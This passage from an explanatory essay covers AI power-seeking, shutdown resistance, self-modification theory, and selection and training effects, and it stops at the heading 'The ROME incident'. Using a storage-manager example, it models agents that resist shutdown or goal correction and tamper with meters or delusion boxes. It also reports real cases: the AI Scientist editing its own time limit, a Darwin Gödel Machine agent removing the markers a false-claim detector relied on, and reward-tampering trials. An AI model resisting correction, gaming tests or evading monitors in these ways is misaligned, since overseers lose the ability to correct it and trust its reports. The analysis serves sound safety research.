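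This is a good objection to the exact probabilities, but defenders need only a substantial chance that an agent learns the wrong goal in training. Agents have done so before, as the coin-collecting agent did. Thorstad agrees that including plenty of shutdown requests in training could improve safety, though he says this advice doesn't rest on the theorem.

### From a useful step to a catastrophe

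Even if power would help an agent, it may not pursue it, and even if it does, it may not go very far. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates three claims:

- Some things, such as power, would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things.
- They will probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

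Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs the last claim, which arguments for the first do not establish. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, a storage manager might have a use for a second disk but leave it alone because it also cares about the company's budget.

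Caring about something else helps only if the agent cares enough. Suppose the first storage manager also wants to obey its operator, and counts disobeying an order to stop as a loss of 5,000 GB. Over one year it will obey, because preventing the stop would gain only 3,340 GB. Over ten years preventing the stop would gain 36,190 GB, so it will disobey. Gains that keep adding up can eventually outweigh any concern with a fixed weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result about a region the agent cares about slightly has the same structure.

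Thorstad calls a version of this "rapid swamping", in which an agent values its goal so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. He asks why anyone should expect developers to build and release such agents. The arithmetic gives no reason to expect that, since it only describes what would happen if an agent added up its concerns in this way. An agent that treats obedience as a strict rule, or that values each additional gigabyte less than the last, might never disobey.

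He also doubts that advanced systems would follow a badly worded goal to extremes, since language models understand much of what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused and explained why this would be wrong. Its answer is weak evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a task. The coding agent deleted PocketOS's database despite its instructions, but it was not seeking power, so that case does not support the catastrophic claim either.

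Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, challenges the thesis in "Instrumental Divergence" (2025). According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he shows that agents would share far fewer instrumental goals under a few constraints on what we assume about their desires. He finds some tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering people might close off options, for instance because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. A tendency to preserve options is also weaker than a tendency to make them as secure as possible. The storage manager might keep its only spare disk to preserve its options without trying to obtain ten more.

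Defenders can accept much of this and still make a narrower claim. If they specify the goal, the horizon and the available actions, as in the first worked example, they can show by simple arithmetic that the agent would gain from preventing a stop. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that this will lead to an existential catastrophe. An operator who wants to be able to switch off a server has reason to worry about much smaller acts of resistance, and Thorstad does not expect sceptics to deny that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations.

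### What a request to stop can change

So far the planned stop has only been an obstacle, but the agent may also learn something from it. Thorstad raises this point against Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem. Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that someone else will press it. He assumes that the agent has preferences that are consistent in several standard ways, plans ahead, and does not care about tampering with the button as such. He proves that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing. The first storage manager fits this description, because it prefers 3,640 GB to 300 GB.

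Thorstad replies that an agent's preferences may change when someone asks it to stop. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the ground, but drops it when told to. If an AI agent cares about respecting people's wishes, a request to stop will mean it is no longer indifferent to tampering with the button, so one of Thornley's assumptions fails. The request is also evidence that continuing may do harm.

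Suppose the storage manager's goal is to do what is valuable to its operator. A day's work is worth 10 points to the operator if the compressor is working correctly and −100 if it is silently corrupting files. The storage manager initially estimates a 1% chance of corruption, so it expects a day's work to be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 points. Then the operator asks it to stop, and it raises its estimate to 20%. It now expects each further day to be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points, so it has a reason to stop and none to interfere with the button.

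An agent whose only goal is to maximise gigabytes saved would have no reason to agree to the same request. A corrupted file takes up no more space than a good one, so corruption does not affect the agent's score. Even the agent that wants to help its operator will agree to stop only if it thinks the chance of corruption is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If it is confident that its compressor works and that the operator has made a mistake, it will expect to do more good by carrying on.

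## What changes when the system can rewrite its own code or goal?

An agent that manages a disk may be able to edit its own program and settings, because they are often stored on that disk. It could then raise its score by changing how it measures the bytes it saves, or damage itself by mistake. Omohundro argued that capable systems would protect their goals from such changes. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modeled this argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way.

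### A model of self-modification

In the usual model of an agent, a policy π chooses an action at each time step t on the basis of everything that has happened so far, and the environment responds with an observation. A utility function u then gives the step a score between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues add a second part to each action:

a_t = (ǎ_t, π_{t+1}) or a_t = (ǎ_t, u_{t+1})

Each action has two parts. The first, ǎ_t, is what the agent does in the world, such as compressing a folder. The second is the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. If the agent picks its current policy or utility function again, it leaves itself unchanged.

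Learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A policy specifies a response to every possible history, so an agent that acts differently because it has seen more is still following the same policy.

The model lets the agent change itself in any way, at any time, without penalty. This is a deliberate overestimate of what real systems can do. If an agent with this much freedom has no reason to misuse it, limiting that freedom should not give it one.

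Everitt and colleagues compare three agents, which differ in how they calculate the value Q of an action:

- **Hedonistic:** Q(h, a_t) = E[u_{t+1}(h′) + γV^π(h′)]
- **Ignorant:** Q(h, a_t) = E[u_t(h′) + γV_t^π(h′)]
- **Realistic:** Q(h, a_t) = E[u_t(h′) + γV_t^{π_{t+1}}(h′)]

In these formulas, h is the history before the action and h′ is the history after it. E is the average over possible observations, using the agent's probabilities, V is the value of everything that follows, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before.

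A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have after that step, u_{t+1}. Ignorant and realistic agents score the whole future with their current utility function, u_t. An ignorant agent assumes that its current policy, π, will keep choosing its actions even if it installs a different one, while a realistic agent works out what the new policy, π_{t+1}, would do.

### Editing the measure of bytes saved

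Suppose a storage manager receives 20 GB of new files a day, and its utility function is the share of that space the manager saves while keeping every file recoverable. Compression saves 10 GB, so a normal day scores 0.5. If each day counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, scoring 0.5 every day gives a total of 5, and scoring 1 every day gives 10.

The storage manager can also replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it would work one more day and then stop, because further work could not improve a perfect score.

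| Agent | Value of keeping the measure | Value of replacing it with a constant 1 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces the measure |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | May do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Keeps the measure |

The hedonistic agent's choice illustrates Theorem 14 in Everitt and colleagues. If π′ is a policy that always installs the constant function, then for every other policy π and every history h,

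V^π(h) ≤ V^π′(h).

The constant function gives a total of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, whatever the agent does to the disk. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent that adopts this function might then care only about surviving to keep receiving its false score, although it might also be indifferent to being shut down. The agent loses nothing by stopping if the function returns 1 for every history, including those in which the agent is off, but it has a reason to keep running if it must be running to collect the score.

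They associate this kind of evaluation with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. But a reward can shape a network during training without becoming the network's goal, so the theorem does not imply that every system trained this way would edit its measure.

Theorem 15 concerns the ignorant agent. If two policies, π and π̃, differ only in what they install as the next policy, the agent gives them the same value:

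V^π̃(h) = V^π(h).

Nothing in the agent's calculation penalizes it for damaging itself, even though it has no goal of doing so. It might overwrite its measure while tidying a settings folder, and it would still predict a score of 5.

An ignorant agent could do worse if its own program took up space that it was supposed to free. The storage manager that has to minimise all bytes on its disk does best by compressing the files first and then deleting its own 2 GB program. An ignorant version would delete the program on the first day, expecting to save 2 GB and carry on compressing.

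For the realistic agent, Theorem 16 gives a guarantee. If the original policy π₁ is optimal, then at every step t,

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

Whatever policy the agent has installed, its next action is worth as much under the original utility function as the action the original policy would have chosen. The proof works step by step. If a new policy would act worse after some possible observation, installing it would lower the average score, because the agent gives every observation at least a small probability. An optimal agent would therefore not install it.

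The realistic storage manager can still change itself, for example by installing a differently written compressor that produces the same archive, or a measure that ranks all outcomes in the same order. The guarantee also covers only histories the agent expects it could reach, so a new policy may contain terrible instructions for situations that the policy's earlier choices rule out.

### What the guarantee assumes

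In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proved that an agent which evaluates the future realistically will not modify itself. He assumed that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, because a change without one would be wasted effort.

Everitt and colleagues drop the requirement that a change be a strict improvement. They point out that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, which would keep their present policy only because every alternative looks equally good. Without a rule for breaking ties, an ignorant agent may damage itself, but a realistic one still makes only harmless changes.

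Their theorem assumes that neither the agent's score nor its observations depend directly on its edits to itself. A storage manager breaks this assumption if its own program takes up space that counts toward its score. Bostrom's agent, which discards part of its goal to save space, is an example. Suppose a rule for restoring files after a rare disk failure takes up 1 MB, the chance of such a failure is one in a million, and without the rule a failure would lower the score by 500 GB. Deleting the rule saves 1 MB and has an expected loss of 0.5 MB, so the agent gains 0.5 MB on average. An agent that predicts all this correctly will delete the rule, though its operator might well prefer to use the extra megabyte and keep it.

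The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what its edits will do. Real programmers and AI systems often don't. Everitt and colleagues say that a more practical theory would have the agent learn the consequences of modifying itself.

### Changing the meter instead of the goal

A realistic agent may leave its utility function alone and tamper with the information that the function receives. Suppose the storage manager's goal is to maximise the free space reported by a monitoring program. Replacing the utility function would work against that goal, but altering the monitor to report 5,000 GB would serve it very well. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote about a chess-playing agent. Their theorem implies that the agent will keep its goal of gaining reward, but it doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program so that it gives reward for lost games.

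Ring and Orseau examine this possibility in an earlier paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagine a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to change its own observations. They argue that an agent seeking reward will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists.

Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it would get without using it. If it uses the box, it can expect at least P, because a working box always pays 1. If it doesn't, it can expect at most Pr + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that a world with no box pays full reward. Using the box is therefore better whenever

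P > 1/(2 − r).

For the storage manager, which earns a reward of 0.5 a day without tampering, the threshold is two thirds. It would probably tamper with the monitor before reaching that threshold, because ordinary work is unlikely to earn full reward in a world where tampering is impossible.

An agent that seeks correct predictions would also use the box, programming it to produce easily predicted observations. The dark room is similar because it makes an agent's observations highly compressible. A storage manager scored on how small its activity log becomes could likewise replace the log with zeros.

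Ring and Orseau find one exception, an agent that seeks knowledge. Its utility rises as its observations rule out more of the possible worlds it started with. Observations it programs for itself can't help with this, so it has no lasting use for the delusion box. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But it would make a poor storage manager. If it initially considers simple worlds more likely, it gains most from observations with high Kolmogorov complexity, which are the hardest to compress.

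In the next version of the setup, the environment can change the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, the agent's program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that sets every observation to zero. The original program can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step, so its reward depends only on whether it remains in place. The best reward-seeking agent with full knowledge of its environment therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

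This gives the storage manager a reason to resist shutdown that is unrelated to unfinished work. After faking the monitor's reading, it could stop compressing data, but it would still lose its whole future score if the operator repaired the monitor or replaced the agent. Ring and Orseau describe these results as statements supported by arguments, not all of which are full proofs. Their agents are also idealised, with more computing power than any real machine could have.

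To address false observations, Hibbard proposes that the agent first use its observations and actions to learn a model of the world, then calculate its utility from the state of that model. The storage manager's goal would then depend on its estimate of the files on the disk, not on the number on the monitor. Altering the monitor would not improve that estimate, because the model would represent the new number as false.

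In one of his examples, an agent observes a variable that is either true or false and scores a point each time it correctly predicts the next value. The variable stays the same for four steps and then takes a new random value. An agent that keeps watching predicts three of every four steps correctly and guesses the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875 points per step. An agent that feeds itself false observations has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so the agent scores higher by observing the real variable.

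Hibbard shows this in two small examples but does not prove it for agents in general. His explanation depends on the world being partly unpredictable. If an agent had a perfect model of a world without chance events, it would have no further use for accurate observations. The designer also has to define the goal in terms that match something in the agent's learned model. A storage manager told to preserve "files" might match the word to entries in the file index, and keep every entry while losing the files' contents.

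### When the first goal was wrong

The realistic agent keeps its original goal, which is useful only if that goal was right. Everitt and colleagues judge all three agents by the original utility function, assuming it captures what the designer wants. They note that if it doesn't, the designer may want to change it and the agent will resist.

Suppose the operator's first measure counts free gigabytes but does not require the files to be recoverable. A realistic agent managing the storage expects to reach 1,000 GB by deleting everything. The operator notices the mistake and prepares a corrected measure, under which the agent would compress the files and reach about 500 GB. The agent judges the correction by its current measure, so the correction looks like a loss of 500 GB. If the agent can easily block the update, it will, and a mistake the operator could have fixed in a minute becomes permanent.

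The theorem does not cover this case because the model leaves out the possibility that someone else changes the agent. But the same reasoning applies, since a realistic agent compares the futures with and without the new measure.

An ignorant agent would be easier to correct. It expects its present policy to continue whatever happens to its settings, so it sees no loss in being corrected. A realistic agent's foresight keeps it from damaging itself but also gives it a reason to resist correction. Some researchers are therefore looking for ways to build an agent that foresees a correction and still accepts it.

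An agent could resist changes to its goal before anyone finds a mistake in it. Everitt and colleagues point out that if a designer intends the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, a realistic agent will have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns. Suppose the storage manager's only goal now is to save space, but its operator's monthly ratings will gradually add the goal of opening files quickly. The later version would save less space, so the agent has a reason to disconnect the ratings.

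This problem arises when learning replaces the agent's goal. If the agent's fixed goal were to do whatever its operator values, it could use the ratings to learn what those values are without changing its utility function, so it would have a reason to keep the ratings.

A realistic agent may also stop exploring. If its program tries unfamiliar compressors on 5% of files, they will usually do slightly worse than the one it normally uses. The agent may therefore remove these trials from its program, even if one of the untried compressors is much better than it estimates.

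### The Gödel machine

A program could avoid many bad changes by proving that each change is an improvement before making it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical program that does this:

1. The program starts with an ordinary method for doing its task and a second method for finding proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function.
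2. It searches for a possible rewrite and a proof that making this rewrite now would bring higher utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
3. If it finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

The comparison in step 2 includes all the rewrites the program might find later, so the program does not accept a small improvement that would prevent a larger one.

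Like the realistic agent, the Gödel machine judges the consequences of a rewrite by its current utility function. Schmidhuber says it may even change that function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. He also gives a version that makes a rewrite as soon as it can prove the rewrite does no harm, which corresponds to the harmless changes in Theorem 16.

A Gödel machine can prove that a rewrite serves its goal even if the goal is a bad one. The usual utility function in *Gödel Machines* is the sum of the rewards the machine expects to receive as input. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine could still use the delusion box. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. In such an environment, it might delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

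The machine may also have reasons to acquire resources. In another of his examples, a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years spends ten of them building faster hardware from materials in its environment. Even if it earned no reward during those ten years, it would earn more in total if the hardware raised its yearly reward by more than about 11% over the remaining 90. A storage manager that could prove a similar gain would also build the hardware.

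Proof is also a very demanding standard. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine has to ignore some useful rewrites however much computing power it has. With limited time and memory, it has to ignore many more. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible implementation was out of reach until powerful language-model agents appeared. In practice, the programs that have rewritten code mostly relied on trial and error.

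### Eurisko and the AI Scientist

One of the earliest examples is Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed around 1980 to discover new ideas and new rules for finding them. Each rule had a rating that rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. Lenat reported that one rule earned a very high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

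The rule left Eurisko's rating system in place but falsified the records that system used, so the result resembles a tampered meter. But none of the three kinds of agent in the model describes how this happened. The rule did not need to predict anything, since a rule that happened to assign itself credit would get a higher rating, and Eurisko would then use it more.

In 2024 the company Sakana AI and its academic partners built the AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to propose machine learning experiments, write the code, run it and write up the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports several unexpected events, which the developers attribute partly to having placed few restrictions on the code. In some cases, when an experiment ran past its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna,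 Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case in which the system raised the limit from two hours to four.

In another run, the system changed an experiment to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model being trained, after every update. The copies took up nearly a terabyte, about the capacity of the storage manager's whole disk. The system once wrote an experiment that kept relaunching itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person intervened.

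Extending the time limit is the closest of these to an instrumental goal, because extra time would help finish the experiment. But it did not change the system's goal, so it does not match the hedonistic agent. A person whose script timed out might make the same edit without thinking of the limit as a restriction. The checkpoints are even weaker evidence of an instrumental goal, because they used up storage as a side effect and *The AI Scientist* does not describe any attempt to obtain more. The repeated launches look like a programming error and are closest to the behavior of the ignorant agent, which fails to predict what its own changes will do.

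The same freedom sometimes helped. The developers had forgotten to create a folder for the results of one set of experiments, and the system fixed the error in every successful run that produced a paper.

Some of the system's experiments also got misleading scores. It trained small language models on several texts, including an extract of Wikipedia used in the Hutter Prize, and tried to make them better at predicting the next character. According to *The AI Scientist*, a few of the system's ideas leaked information about later text to the models. This made their predictions look better, just as a compressor does well when its program already contains part of the file. The leaks may have been mistakes, since the system often implemented ideas incorrectly.

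These cases show what such systems can do but not how often they do it. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 anecdotes for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how many runs were uneventful.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. They then repeated the following steps 80 times:

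1. The system picks an agent from its archive. It favours agents that score well and have produced few working descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. That agent studies the record of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. It keeps the agent if the code runs and the agent can still edit code.

Only the code around the agents' language model changed. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements included better editing tools and handling of long inputs. A comparison system in which the original agent made all the changes did worse, so the agents had apparently become better at improving themselves.

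Tests are much easier than proofs, but they can miss rare faults. Suppose the storage manager writes a faster compressor that corrupts one file in 10,000, and tests it on 1,000 files. The test has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. If the storage manager then uses the new compressor on a million files, it will corrupt about 100 of them.

A program can also pass a test by interfering with it. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to try to stop agents from claiming to have used a tool when they had not. The detector for these false claims relied on markers in the record of tool use. One of the new agents removed the markers, which disabled the detector without fixing the fault.

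This is again closest to a tampered meter. The agent could edit the markers that the detector read, although it did not control the detector itself or replace its goal with a constant. It resembles a storage manager that leaves the monitoring program alone but deletes the log the program uses to count lost files. We can't tell from the outcome alone whether the language model meant to fool the detector, but the system would tend to favour a high-scoring change either way.

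Zhang and colleagues prevented the agents from changing the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. This stopped an agent from declaring itself the winner, but it did not protect the information used to calculate the scores.

### Agents that keep changing after release

Other self-modifying agents can change while they are in use. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, and Gödel Agent, which alters its program as it runs. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Gödel Agent and a newer system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. If an agent can rewrite that procedure, it can change or remove any safeguard placed there.

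The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, comes somewhat closer to the realistic agent's foresight. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, it guides its search by measuring how productive a whole family of descendants is. This matters when a change looks good at first but leads to poor later versions. The measure still depends on test scores, so it would not expose a family of agents that all inherited the same way of fooling the test.

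An agent can also become less safe without editing its own program. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves through experience. They call changes that lead to undesirable or harmful results "misevolution". They found that agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and that some introduced security weaknesses when they created or reused tools. Even agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had these problems.

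The weaknesses in new tools fit the ignorant agent fairly well, because the agent adds code to itself without foreseeing the harm. Memory changes an agent's behavior in a different way. Suppose the storage manager keeps notes on which jobs pleased its operator. After a hundred successful clean-ups, the notes mostly describe quick deletions, and the agent may delete a folder that it would have asked about on its first day. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, this agent has not modified itself, since it is following the same policy with a longer history. Their guarantee for realistic agents therefore protects the operator only if the original policy already handled that history well.

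## How can training or selection produce such behaviour without a plan?

An agent can take up storage or computing power without working out that they are useful. Selection among many programs, or training that repeatedly adjusts a single one, can keep or strengthen whatever has done well so far. Taking resources can then spread simply because it worked, as Eurisko's rule for claiming credit did.

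### Programs competing for memory

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes experiments with Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves into a shared memory of 60,000 instructions. He started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor", which could only copy itself:

1. It finds the markers at its beginning and end and calculates its own length.
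2. It reserves a block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. The block becomes a new program with its own simulated processor.

Ray gave the programs no goal, but their copies compete for processor time and memory. The processors take turns, so a program that needs fewer turns to copy itself leaves more descendants. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 programs and their unfinished offspring fill 80% of the memory. A "reaper" then starts removing programs, generally the oldest first, although programs that make errors move up the queue. Random copying errors produce new variants.

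Within the first few million steps, runs typically produced a parasite. One kind, 45 instructions long, can arise from a single flipped bit. The ancestor's copying routine starts with the marker 1100, and the program ends with the marker 1110. If that flip changes 1100 to 1110, the program treats the start of its copying routine as its own end. It then copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring have no copying routine.

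Such an offspring cannot reproduce on its own, but Tierra lets programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it. When the short program searches for a copying routine, it finds one in a nearby host and runs it. This doesn't harm the host directly, but the host now competes with a program that needs only 56% as much space. If the parasites crowd out too many hosts, the parasites' searches start to fail, the reaper removes them, and the hosts recover.

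Further variants followed:

| Program | Length in instructions | How it copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Uses its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Uses a host's routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Uses its own routine and drives out the 45-instruction parasite |
| Later parasite | 51 | Uses a resistant host's routine |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Uses its own routine and takes over parasites' processors |
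| Social program | 61 | Works only next to a similar program |
| Cheater | 27 | Takes control of a processor as it passes between two social programs |

The hyper-parasite shows how much the result can look like a plan. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaces the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own. From then on, that processor copies the hyper-parasite. This behaviour depends on just two changes to how the ancestor's code works, which spread because programs with them left more copies.

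Whether programs became shorter depended on how Tierra divided processor time. The ancestor program needs about 813 steps to copy itself, or roughly ten per instruction. If every turn lasted 40 steps, it would need about 20 turns, while a 45-instruction program copying at the same rate would need about 11. But if longer programs got proportionally longer turns, both would need the same number of turns, so the shorter program would not finish sooner.

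Ray ran the system longest under this neutral rule. Programs of around 80 instructions dominated for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps, then abruptly gave way to programs of 400 to 800 instructions. When he favoured large programs, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions, over a third of the memory. Selection therefore shortened or lengthened programs depending on the rule.

Selection could lead a storage manager to hoard memory without planning to. Suppose a firm runs one copy each of 100 versions on a shared server and makes more copies of those that finish the most jobs. One version has a bug that stops it releasing working memory after a job. It spends less time waiting for memory, so it finishes more jobs and is copied more often. If its numbers grow by 10% a night relative to the other versions, it would make up half of all copies after about 48 nights, even though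 no version had predicted that hoarding memory would help.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's first self-copying program himself, so Tierra doesn't show how such a program could arise. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and treated them as programs in a tiny language, in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, they joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran the combined code for a limited number of steps and split it again. The code could rewrite either half. They set no objective and never added or removed a program.

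Self-copying programs took hold within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Once one exists, it can spread quickly because it overwrites the program it runs alongside with a copy of itself, and both copies can do the same in later rounds. These programs arose mainly because the code modified itself, and they appeared even when the researchers turned off random mutations. But no self-copying programs have appeared in SUBLEQ, another minimal language, where the shortest known ones are considerably longer.

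Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used compression to detect these takeovers. Their measure compares how varied the individual bytes are with how far the whole memory compresses. Random bytes are varied and hardly compress, so they score close to zero. A memory full of copies of one program also has varied bytes but compresses very well, so its score is high. A storage manager judged by its compression ratio would do very well on a disk full of such copies, even if they had overwritten every useful file.

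These experiments show that code can gain memory and processor time without representing any goal. They are weaker evidence about AI agents, which do not usually reproduce. In an AI agent, training is the more likely source of an unplanned habit.

### How training strengthens a useful step

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a scoring program gives the attempt a reward, and the training software adjusts the agent's network. A team at Alibaba used this method to train a coding agent called ROME, described in *Let It Flow* (2025). The simplest version of the adjustment, known as REINFORCE, is:

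change in θ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, α for the size of the adjustment, R for the attempt's reward and b for the average reward. The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes the chosen action a more likely in situation s. The adjustment makes everything the agent did in an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above average, and less likely if it scored below.

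Training strengthens a useful step because it occurs more often in good attempts than in bad ones. An irrelevant action occurs about equally often in both, so the adjustments training makes to it tend to cancel out over many attempts.

Suppose the storage manager asks for a second disk in half of its practice runs. It finishes 80% of jobs with the extra disk and 40% without it, and each finished job earns 1 point. The overall average is 0.6 points, so runs with a request earn 0.2 more than that on average, and runs without one earn 0.2 less. Training makes actions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, so requests become more common. The training formula uses only the agent's actions and the rewards that followed, so the agent never has to predict that a disk will help.

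The practice jobs affect what the agent learns. If every job were short of space, the agent would earn the same reward whether it had learned to "ask for a disk when space is short" or to "ask for a disk at the start of every job". After training, it might ask for a disk even when the existing one was almost empty. If some practice jobs had ample space and the agent lost a point for each request, training would discourage requests in those jobs.

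### Keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this kind of failure in a simple video game. An agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, but picking up a key earns nothing, so keys are useful only for opening chests.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. With five keys and ten chests, for example, an agent can open at most five chests and needs every key to do so. Collecting all the keys is therefore an excellent strategy.

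The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. With ten keys and five chests, the agent needs only five keys. But it routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and it earned much less reward than in training. The detours lowered its total because each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 0.1%, so a 100-step detour would reduce the value of a chest by almost 10%.

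Sometimes the agent also tried to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. It could spend the rest of the game doing this without opening the remaining chests. An agent that understood what keys were for would have no reason to do that, so the mistake suggests that the agent had learned to pursue anything that looked like a key.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because it finds them more often than it opens chests, which makes "collect keys" easier to learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar maze and explains why training may not correct this. With three keys and ten chests, an agent that values both behaves much like one that values only chests. It may collect keys a little too early, but it still opens chests. The difference becomes obvious only when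 there are many more keys than chests.

A storage manager trained on jobs that were always short of space might learn to seek spare disks even when it doesn't need them. It might then attach all 100 idle disks on a company's network before starting three small compression jobs. Instrumental reasoning would lead it to stop once it had enough space for those jobs, but a learned attraction to disks might lead it to keep adding more.

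The experiment used a small network trained on one game, and the researchers inferred the agent's goal from its behaviour. They acknowledge that other goals might explain the same behaviour. Their results still show that a trained agent can keep acquiring something after it stops being useful.

### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that we should not expect training to turn reward itself into a goal, though this might be possible if training can turn keys into one.

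The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. A storage manager of this kind would rather add points to its own record than compress the files. The next table compares the reward optimizer with two other agents that training might produce.

| What training has produced | An extra disk is available but neither helps nor earns points | The agent can edit its points record instead of compressing |
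|---|---|---|
| Reward as a goal | Leaves the disk alone | Edits the record |
| Compressed, recoverable files as a goal | Leaves the disk alone | Compresses the files |
| A habit of attaching disks | Attaches the disk | Probably ignores the record, if it never edited one in training |

All three agents might have behaved identically in training, if disks were always useful and nobody could edit the record.

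The coin-collecting agent's behaviour supports Turner's view. During training, Langosco and colleagues always placed the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. One part of the agent's network chose actions, while another predicted future reward. When the researchers made the wall passable, the predicted reward was highest just before the wall. The agent kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there, so it was not simply heading for the place where its network predicted the most reward.

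Turner added a note to his essay in September 2023 limiting the argument to "model-free policy gradient" training, which includes REINFORCE. These methods adjust the agent's actions directly, without having it plan using a model of the world. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion of the disagreement, the writer Gwern disputed Turner's conclusion and argued that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning methods. For example, the board-game program AlphaZero looks ahead for moves that it predicts will lead to a win, which is what its training rewards.

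Critics also argue that the limit doesn't fully protect Turner's claim. Even model-free training can produce a network that has learned to plan, and that network might plan to get more reward. Whether it does depends on what it has learned, and calling the training method "model-free" doesn't rule it out.

Turner still thinks training is unlikely to produce a reward optimizer spontaneously, but he considers it more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that a system could hardly begin by seeking reward because it would not know about reward early in training. He has dropped that argument because language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already has thoughts about pursuing reward, reinforcement learning can strengthen them.

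He also distinguishes pursuing reward from exploiting a faulty task. A coding agent that writes the expected test answers into its program may want a high score, or it may have learned that this counts as finishing the job. Even an agent that writes "this will get more reward" in its reasoning may be using "reward" loosely to mean success.

In 2024 Anthropic tested whether its Claude model, led in stages through easier forms of cheating, would go on to change its own reward function. The model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This low rate is evidence against a strong general tendency to tamper with reward. But an agent could value reward and still leave the reward function alone, perhaps because it did not notice the opportunity or expected to get caught.

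### The ROME incident

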